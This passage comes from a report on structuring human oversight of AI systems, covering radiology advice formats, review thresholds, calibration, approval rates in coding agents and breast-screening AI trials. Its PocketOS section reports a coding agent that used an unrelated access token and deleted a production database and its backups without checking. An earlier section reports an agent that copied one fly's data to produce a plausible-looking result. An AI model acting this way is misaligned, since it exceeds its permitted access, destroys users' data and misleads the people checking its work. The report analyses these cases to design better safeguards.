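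The step-by-step format helped most. Radiologists who had it were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. Neither of the other formats produced a statistically significant improvement over no AI.

Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when they saw the list. With the list, if GPT-4's first choice was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% of cases when the accompanying explanation was factually correct and in 80% when it wasn't. With the bare diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. Step-by-step reasoning has only one figure, 30%, because every wrong diagnosis in that format came with a wrong explanation.

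Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong advice less often when shown the reasoning than when shown the list, but they followed it about as rarely when shown a diagnosis with no explanation. The reasoning's advantage over the diagnosis alone seems to come from radiologists following correct advice somewhat more often when they could read the reasoning.

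GPT-4's accuracy also differed between formats. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when only the first item on its list counted. Some radiologists therefore had better advice as well as a better explanation, and the advice was wrong in different cases in each format. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But it no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed cases where the format could have mattered most, so the result doesn't show that format is irrelevant.

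GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, a result that matters more to those who put capability first. The best format reduced the accuracy lost by having radiologists make the final decision, but didn't eliminate the loss.

### A right number from a wrong method

In all these experiments, an answer is either right or wrong. Scientists also need to know how an agent reached its answer. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers test agents on ordinary analysis tasks. One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that went on and off. The agent had to average each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, then average those values across the group.

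The agent produced a tidy file with figures within the tolerance the researchers had set, so it would have passed if they had looked only at the output. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly as a stand-in for all the others, in effect copying its data. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The researchers called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

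Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second. The average is 3, with a standard error of about 0.7, which reflects how much the flies differ. An agent that takes the shortcut of using the third fly's result for all five also gets an average of 3, but with a standard error of zero. It appears to have measured five flies in perfect agreement when it measured only one. If it had picked the first fly, it would have reported an average of 1.

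The matching average therefore gives no reason to trust the agent with the next set of flies. It is also weak evidence about flies in general, because it no longer contains the individual differences that would show whether the light affects most of them. Passi and Singh distinguish between a method and an agent's working. A method is an agreed procedure that other scientists can repeat and challenge, while an agent's working is the steps it happens to take towards a goal. Someone ordering a pizza only needs the right pizza to arrive, but a biologist needs a method because her claim is only as reliable as the procedure behind it.

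A benchmark that scores only the final number counts cases like the fly analysis as correct, so it understates the model error rate for scientific work. A reviewer who sees only that number can't detect the problem, however careful she is. She wouldn't need the full trace, though. A table with one row per fly would probably have been enough, because the values would have been the same in every row.

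The laboratory's lead researcher described another hazard, in which the agent's steps are sound but the data are misaligned. The task is to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. The agent calculates the leg's speed, smooths it and labels the leg as swinging when the speed exceeds a threshold. It must do this only for frames in which the fly is walking, which are listed in a separate file. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others 1. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame.

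No error message appears, and the plots still look plausible. The researcher first checks the output by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as a fly walks. This quickly exposes some mistakes, such as tracking the wrong points on the body, but the legs still alternate when the labels are one frame off. Suppose a full step takes 20 frames, half of them in the air. A one-frame shift then mislabels two frames in every step, one at the start of the swing and one at the end. The total time in the air stays the same, so a summary of it would look right, but any claim about exactly when the leg lifts would be wrong.

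To catch this, a reviewer needs different evidence, such as a few video frames beside their labels, or a program that checks whether the files use the same numbering. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that builders show selected cues tied to likely failures instead of everything the agent did. But someone has to anticipate the failure first. They also advise against relying on the agent's own explanation of its steps, which can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their vignettes show that these failures can pass an output check, but don't measure how often this happens.

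### Trust in unchecked synthesis

Literature reviews pose a similar problem, because a fluent summary with citations looks much the same whether or not anyone has compared it with the papers. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people, mostly students and researchers, who had used a system called CoSLR for about 15 minutes. Its AI agents draft research questions and search terms, analyse papers and write a review. It has mandatory checkpoints for the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report, but a user can pass each one with a single confirmation.

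Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they trusted the system's summaries and reports without additional human checking; 35% gave a 4 or 5, and 30% gave a 1 or 2. Those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30).

The survey measured attitudes after a brief trial. Islam and colleagues didn't observe whether anyone skipped a check, and some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the mandatory checkpoints. They also didn't measure the quality of the summaries, so they can't say whether the trust was misplaced. But the survey shows that a substantial minority of participants still felt little need for further checking after using a system with compulsory checkpoints.

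However, about 70% of participants said they would prefer more opportunities to intervene by hand, and some asked for clearer links between the generated text and the papers behind it. Such links would help a reviewer check whether a sentence matches its source, but they wouldn't show her relevant papers that the search had missed. To find those, she would need the search terms and the list of excluded papers.

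Islam and colleagues propose making checkpoints more demanding where an unnoticed error would do the most harm, for instance by requiring the user to open a cited source or check particular claims against it. They have not yet compared such checkpoints with single-click ones.

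## Rules for what goes to a human

Checking claims against their sources takes time, and few organisations can do it for every output. An escalation rule specifies in advance which outputs a person will check.

### The threshold

The model error rate, p, is an average, and some outputs are much likelier to be wrong than others. Let r be the estimated probability that one particular output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output gets through, and c the cost of a review. A review saves rqL on average, because the output is wrong with probability r and the reviewer then corrects it with probability q. It costs c, plus an average of (1 − r)fL for correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review therefore pays when

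rqL > c + (1 − r)fL

which is the same as

r > (c + fL)/((q + f)L)

Suppose a wrong analysis costs the biologist's laboratory 1,000 and a check costs 20. The reviewer corrects 80% of wrong analyses and spoils 1% of correct ones. The threshold chance of error for sending an analysis to a person is then 30/810, or about 3.7%, so an analysis with a 5% chance of being wrong should go to a person and one with a 2% chance should not.

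If a wrong analysis costs only 100, the threshold rises to 26%. If it costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 1.5%. Higher stakes barely lower it further, and it never drops below the break-even rate, f/(q + f), here 1.2%, because the reviewer's own mistakes become more expensive along with the model's. If the reviewer becomes less attentive and q drops from 80% to 30%, the threshold rises to 9.7%.

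Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 analyses, of which 50 are wrong, and the model marks 100 of the 1,000 as doubtful. The table compares four cases.

| Policy | Wrong at the end | Losses plus review costs |
|---|---|---|
| Review none | 50 | 50,000 |
| Review all | 19.5 | 39,500 |
| Review the doubtful 100, which contain 41 of the errors | 17.8 | 19,790 |
| Review the doubtful 100, which contain 14 of the errors | 39.7 | 41,660 |

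When the model's doubts are well placed, reviewing only the doubtful analyses halves the total cost. It also leaves slightly fewer errors than reviewing everything, because only 1% of the other 900 analyses are wrong and reviewers would spoil more of them than they fixed. Some experimental evidence supports concentrating attention this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a test in which people who saw only flagged cases caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour by agents than people who oversaw everything, with the same low rate of false alarms. Triage by risk score in mammography applies the same idea.

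### Confident errors

An escalation rule based on confidence works only as well as the model is calibrated. In the last row of the table, the model is as accurate as before, but most of its errors are in analyses it marked as safe, which nobody reviews. The laboratory would do better to review everything.

Part of calibration is whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. In autumn 2026, the lowest rate on the firm's leaderboard was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. In November, the firm put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

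Suppose two models know equally much, each failing to answer 20 of 100 questions correctly, and the same rule sends every "I don't know" to a person. If the first model gives a wrong answer in 4% of its failures and says "I don't know" in the rest, about one wrong answer gets through without review and 19 questions go to the person. If the second gives a wrong answer in 59% of its failures, about 12 wrong answers get through and only eight questions go to the person.

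Readiness to admit ignorance thus doesn't simply follow from knowing more. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%. Developers can also improve a model's readiness to admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It was back up to 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that such gains don't always last across releases.

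Scoring is part of the problem, because a model does best by always guessing on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis argues that such tests have led models to guess. Its own net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and gives zero for an admission of ignorance. Under that score, a model should guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. But the laboratory wants to see everything with more than a 3.7% chance of error, and a model that behaved perfectly by the benchmark's standard would still give answers with a 40% chance of being wrong. The laboratory therefore needs the model to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, not just decide whether to answer.

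To correct a model that is consistently overconfident, someone can group its past outputs by stated confidence, find the share of each group that was wrong, and use that share as r. This makes the error estimates accurate, but it can't make the model better at telling its good work from its bad. In the last row of the table, the corrected figures would be 4% for the "safe" analyses and 14% for the doubtful ones. Both are above the threshold, so every analysis goes to the reviewer.

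These counts have to include outputs that the rule released without review. If people check only the escalated cases, they learn how many of those were false alarms but nothing about errors in the outputs the rule released. The remedy is to audit a random sample of released outputs. Jarmak recommends including the kinds of cases where the rule is most likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work.

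The sample has to be fairly large. Among 300 released analyses, an auditor would expect about three errors if 1% are wrong and 12 if 4% are, and that difference is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. With 30 analyses, she would most likely see none or one in either case. She can spread the 300 over several months, as long as neither the model nor the work changes much.

### Automate or assist

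So far the choice has been between releasing an output and having someone check it. An organisation can also hand the whole decision to a person, with or without the AI's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a way to choose among these arrangements without testing each one.

Their method applies to yes-or-no questions and needs one measured curve, V(x), the share of cases that people get right when they see the AI's calibrated probability, x, that the answer is yes. If the AI decides alone and picks the more likely answer, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If this exceeds V(x), the AI should decide the case, and otherwise a person should. This amounts to the escalation rule with a review cost of zero, except that q and f can vary with the confidence the person sees.

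The shape of the curve also determines what to tell the person. If V curves upward, people do best on average when they see the exact probability. If it doesn't, for instance because a confident figure makes people stop trying, a vaguer signal may work better.

Agarwal and colleagues' main assumption is that accuracy depends only on the probability people see, not on how the AI expresses it or which cases produced it. This assumption lets them predict how well any division of cases would work, even with a different AI.

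In a July 2024 test of the method on fact-checking, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They could search the web, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69. When it gave even odds, for example, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better to accept its answer.

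In September 2024, a second group of participants worked under five policies based on these results. The table adds GPT-4o alone for comparison.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
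| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first group were within 1.6 percentage points of every result. Dividing the cases beat both the AI alone and people with AI advice, which supports the case for structure. The benefit came from deciding who handled which case, since showing people the AI's probability on the cases they kept added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

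People lost accuracy on the AI's confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave even odds, though this seems to have done little harm to their accuracy. By contrast, in an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, professional radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI's advice too little weight. A hospital therefore couldn't use the fact-checkers' curve and would have to measure its own.

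Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of cases to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy gain over the AI alone would be 0.4 percentage points, down from 2.3 with GPT-4o. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

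People would have to judge about 35 statements for each additional correct answer, up from about 20 with GPT-4o. If each judgement costs 20, avoiding one error costs about 700, which is still worthwhile if an error costs 1,000 but not if it costs 500.

No one worked with Sol in this study. The estimate comes from applying the 2024 curve to Sol's probabilities. The statements on which Sol's confidence is still low may also be harder for people, and if so, even 0.4 points would be too high. Of the 20 apparent errors by Sol that the researchers checked, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

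### Confidence, stakes and irreversibility

A rule based on stakes sends outputs to a human according to how much harm an error could do, so it works even if the model can't detect its own errors. A hospital can send every chemotherapy dose to a pharmacist, however confident the model is. But nearly all of those doses will be right, which makes it harder for the pharmacist to stay alert and creates more chances to change a correct dose to a wrong one.

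Irreversibility is a separate matter. An email is impossible to take back but usually harmless, while a wrong diagnosis in a draft report could be serious but is easy to fix until someone acts on it. What matters is whether anyone can still repair the error after release. If someone notices it in time with probability d and repairs it at cost U, and the full harm is otherwise H, then

L = dU + (1 − d)H

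Suppose permanently losing a folder of raw data would cost the laboratory 100,000, and restoring it would cost 500. If the folder can't be restored, L is 100,000. If the system keeps deleted folders for a while and there is a 95% chance that someone notices the deletion in time, L is about 5,500.

For an approval gate, a false correction usually means refusing a sound action, which costs a delay rather than L. If a delay costs 100 and everything else stays the same, the laboratory should review a permanent deletion when the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1 in 3,800. If the laboratory can undo the deletion, the threshold rises to about 1 in 210. An undo function therefore replaces some human review, and it works on errors the model was confident about.

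Organisations can combine these triggers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how users of the company's Claude models can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". They might let an agent read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Jarmak would also consider how novel a case is, how good the evidence is and whether automated monitors give conflicting results, and warns against reducing all this to a single unexplained risk score.

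Human review has to come before an irreversible step such as a deployment, because a reviewer who sees it afterwards can only document it. The rule for sending actions to a reviewer also has to be selective. A monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million of them, which can overload reviewers.

A rule that sends only irreversible actions to a human might rarely interrupt agents. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classed only 0.8% as irreversible. But Claude did the classifying, and it saw each action without the rest of the session. To apply the rule, a system would have to recognise irreversible actions before agents take them.

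### What users approve

The same publication, from February 2026, shows how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble.

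Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% were to ask for missing passwords, tokens or access, and only 11% were to ask for approval before an action.

These data describe behaviour and don't measure the quality of the output, because nobody checked whether the finished code was right. An interruption may prevent an error, introduce one or do neither. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more errors, or because they assign harder tasks, on which Claude makes more errors. We also can't tell from the number of clarifying questions how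 often Claude should have asked one but didn't.

Anthropic reports that among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product also improved during those months, so the drop in interventions may have been a result of the better work rather than its cause.

Later figures come closer to a detection rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits. The 97% figure is hard to interpret by itself because most of the actions are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the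 refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

With a detection rate of 13.6%, the threshold in the laboratory example would rise from 3.7% to about 21%. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised detection to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests don't make people act safely, but points out that the check misses 11% of dangerous commands. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools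 that they could use to do harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its login credentials.

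The agent decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's programming interface carried out the command without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored on the same volume.

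PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

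A confidence rule would have helped only if the agent had recognized that it was uncertain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the command, but it is consistent with a confident error, which a confidence rule doesn't catch. A rule requiring approval for anything in production would have failed for the same reason if the agent had to decide when it applied.

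PocketOS did have a written rule against its agent running destructive or irreversible commands in Git, the system that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, though the agent described it as a violation in its explanation. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems the model connects to must enforce the limits.

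An approval gate in Cursor would have given someone the chance to refuse. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a developer who thought the agent was working in staging might well have approved it. Crane suggests that Railway should make a person type the volume's name before deleting it, in a way that an agent can't complete by itself. If the name shows what the volume contains, the person would then know what they were about to delete.

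A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion without relying on anyone to notice the problem. Crane and Railway disagree about whether one was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to staging should have blocked the command unless staging and production shared the volume, which the agent said it hadn't checked. A token that could only manage web addresses, which is what Crane thought he had, would have blocked the command whether or not the volume was shared.

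An undo period would have made the deletion far less damaging, though it wouldn't have prevented it. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface erased them immediately. Railway (2026) has since given the interface the same 48-hour period. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with an undo period the database could probably have been restored the same afternoon.

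Crane stresses that he was using the best model available, with explicit safety rules. A later model might be less likely to guess, or might ask for credentials instead of searching for them, but nobody can tell from one incident how often agents make these mistakes. The narrow token would have protected the bookings of PocketOS's customers whatever the model's error rate. The agent could still have made mistakes with the web addresses, which could have taken PocketOS offline.

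## Second readers and triage in breast screening

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, however unlikely cancer is. AI can sort the mammograms, replace a radiologist, act as an extra reader or warn a radiologist who may have missed something. Researchers have tested all four uses on large numbers of women, and probably no other expert task offers as much evidence about how different oversight structures affect the final result.

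In double reading, two radiologists each judge the images without knowing the other's opinion. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If at least one does, the case usually goes to consensus or arbitration, where radiologists decide together whether to recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

An interval cancer is one that comes to light after a normal screening result and before the next round. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds:

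sensitivity = cancers found at screening/(cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity here is a proportion, unlike the d′ of signal detection theory. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme doesn't recall.

### AI triage to one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

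The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas but kept the marks hidden until the radiologist revealed them. Radiologists were told to do this only at the end of their own reading, and to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

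Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to create what they call a "beneficial bias", intended to make radiologists slower to recall a woman when cancer was unlikely and quicker when it was likely. The score can shift a reader's threshold case by case, unlike the low-prevalence effect, which shifts it for a whole queue.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
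| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The last three rows come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

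AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening than standard reading, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, compared with 93). The rise in sensitivity therefore doesn't mean that AI prevented a similar share of interval cancers. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, most of the other 65 cancers probably had counterparts in the standard group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. Some of those will turn up at a later screening, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm. The extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which suggests that many were worth finding. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

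Some health authorities are already acting on this evidence. Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) report in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that an Italian guideline panel now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two human readers examine each mammogram.

### AI in place of a radiologist

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital that compared four arrangements for the first reading of mammograms from the same 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI program from Lunit read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed the case and could now see the AI's score and marks. The researchers could then work out what would have happened if only some of the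 three had done the first reading.

| First readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

AI alone was non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning that it didn't find more than 15% fewer cancers, the margin set in advance. The confidence interval runs from 7% fewer cancers found to 4% more. AI alone also led to 47% fewer recalls.

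This result is the most favourable in breast screening for those who put capability first, but the AI worked alone only for the first reading. Radiologists still discussed every case it flagged and dismissed nearly three-quarters of them. Under this arrangement, about 94% of women would get a normal result without any radiologist seeing their images.

The radiologists in these discussions also knew whether their colleagues had seen anything suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them too ready to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged, which made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it is. But an AI-only programme would probably recall more than 861 women, because the radiologists would not have two normal human readings to reassure them.

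The second row fits the earlier point about correlated misses. Of the 269 known cancers, the two radiologists together missed 19, while one radiologist and the AI together missed eight. These figures exclude cancers that all three missed. Because every woman had all three readings, later interval cancers can't show which arrangement would have been safest.

It also matters which radiologist the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated replacing either the first or the second reader, with the same software and threshold, in a programme where the second readers were more experienced and more accurate. Replacing the second reader therefore removed more human skill, and the researchers had expected it to find fewer cancers.

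### AI as an extra reader

A programme can instead keep both radiologists and add the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this for 15,356 German women. The radiologists read the examinations without seeing the AI's results. Any examination that the AI gave a risk score of 10 went to the consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's result.

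The number of cancers found rose from 105 to 115. Cases sent for consensus discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, so each additional cancer took about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that tends to have a good prognosis. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are small, but they show why a count of cancers can be misleading if the AI and radiologists miss cancers of different severity.

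*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish study in which the AI's result was revealed only after double reading and any arbitration were over. The AI flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women whom the radiologists had decided not to recall. Reviewers looked again, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that routine reading had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so a prompt about a particular spot changed the outcome even after several people had looked. Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less.

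The researchers also simulated other ways of using the same software. In their preferred one, the AI would replace the second reader whenever its result matched the first reader's decision not to recall, and the extra review would remain in place. This would still have detected all 11 additional cancers and cut human readings by 31% if one person arbitrated, but only by 19% if three did. The simulation assumes that radiologists would read the same way under every arrangement.

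### Optional AI with a safety alert

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

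The software, made by Vara, helped in two ways. It tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal" in the list of cases waiting to be read, so radiologists saw the tag before they looked at the images. For the 1.5% of examinations it rated most suspicious, it showed a safety alert only if the radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

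Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts the software showed, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other reader might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which moved cancers into the comparison group. The researchers' checks support the adjustment, but more than half of the estimated gain depends on it. Vara also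 took part in the study.

PRAIM also shows unusually directly what people add when they check outputs the model is confident about. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the model had tagged "normal". Twenty had cancer, so there were about 94 false alarms for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading and detection still almost 17% higher. Whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the extra readings and recalls depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

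### What arbitration discards

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) have studied arbitration most closely, in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Using old mammograms from two London centres, they replaced the second reader's opinion with the output of a Google AI program. Then 22 readers arbitrated the cases as they normally would. Because the records covered the following 39 months, the researchers could also check whether the AI had flagged cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

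| | Two human readers, before → after arbitration | One human reader and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Later interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the pair that included the AI flagged more than twice as many of the cancers diagnosed later as the two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. An organisation that bought this software to find cancers early would have got little of that benefit, because its staff overruled the software's flags.

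The arbitrators had reasons to overrule the AI. When it was the second reader, they decided against recalling about 117 women with cancer, including those whose cancer was found later, but they also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a radiologist who looked there had good reason to see no cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest improving the software and making its reasons easier to understand.

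The amount of extra work depended on each centre's existing arbitration rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose by 142%. The other already arbitrated every suspected cancer, including those both readers agreed on, and its arbitrations rose by 22%.

### Separating structure from capability

MASAI introduced the software and changed the reading arrangement at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain in detection. Unlike those in the standard group, radiologists in the AI group had risk scores, marks on the images and a rule about the riskiest women, and they usually had no second reader. Dropping the second reader for 93% of examinations should, on its own, have lowered detection. Detection rose, so the software's information must have been useful, but presenting it differently might have helped more or less.

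Radiologists also made the final decisions. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the software placed at extra-high risk. Recalling that whole group automatically would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did recall.

The clearest evidence about capability comes from the AI's readings on its own. In the German third-reader study, it flagged 102 of the 115 known cancers, compared with 88 for the average radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, it did about as well as two radiologists. The ScreenTrustCAD table also gives the clearest evidence about structure, because every row covers the same software and the same women. The arrangement with the most recalls had twice as many as the one with the fewest, but found only 9% more cancers. In that study, at least, structure affected false alarms and workload much more than missed cancers.

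Comparisons between trials are much weaker. The German third-reader study used the same algorithm as MASAI, but detection rose by 9.5% in the German study and 29% in MASAI. The difference may not be due to MASAI's triage, because German double reading already found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in Sweden, and recalled more than twice as large a share of women, so the AI had less left to find. The confidence intervals also overlap.

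Comparison is harder still when the software differs. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms by itself. On average, the software had an 89% chance of ranking a mammogram with cancer above one without, but in a new programme that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. They also found that non-randomised studies gave larger and more precise estimates of the gain in detection than randomised and paired trials, and noted that confounding would produce this pattern.

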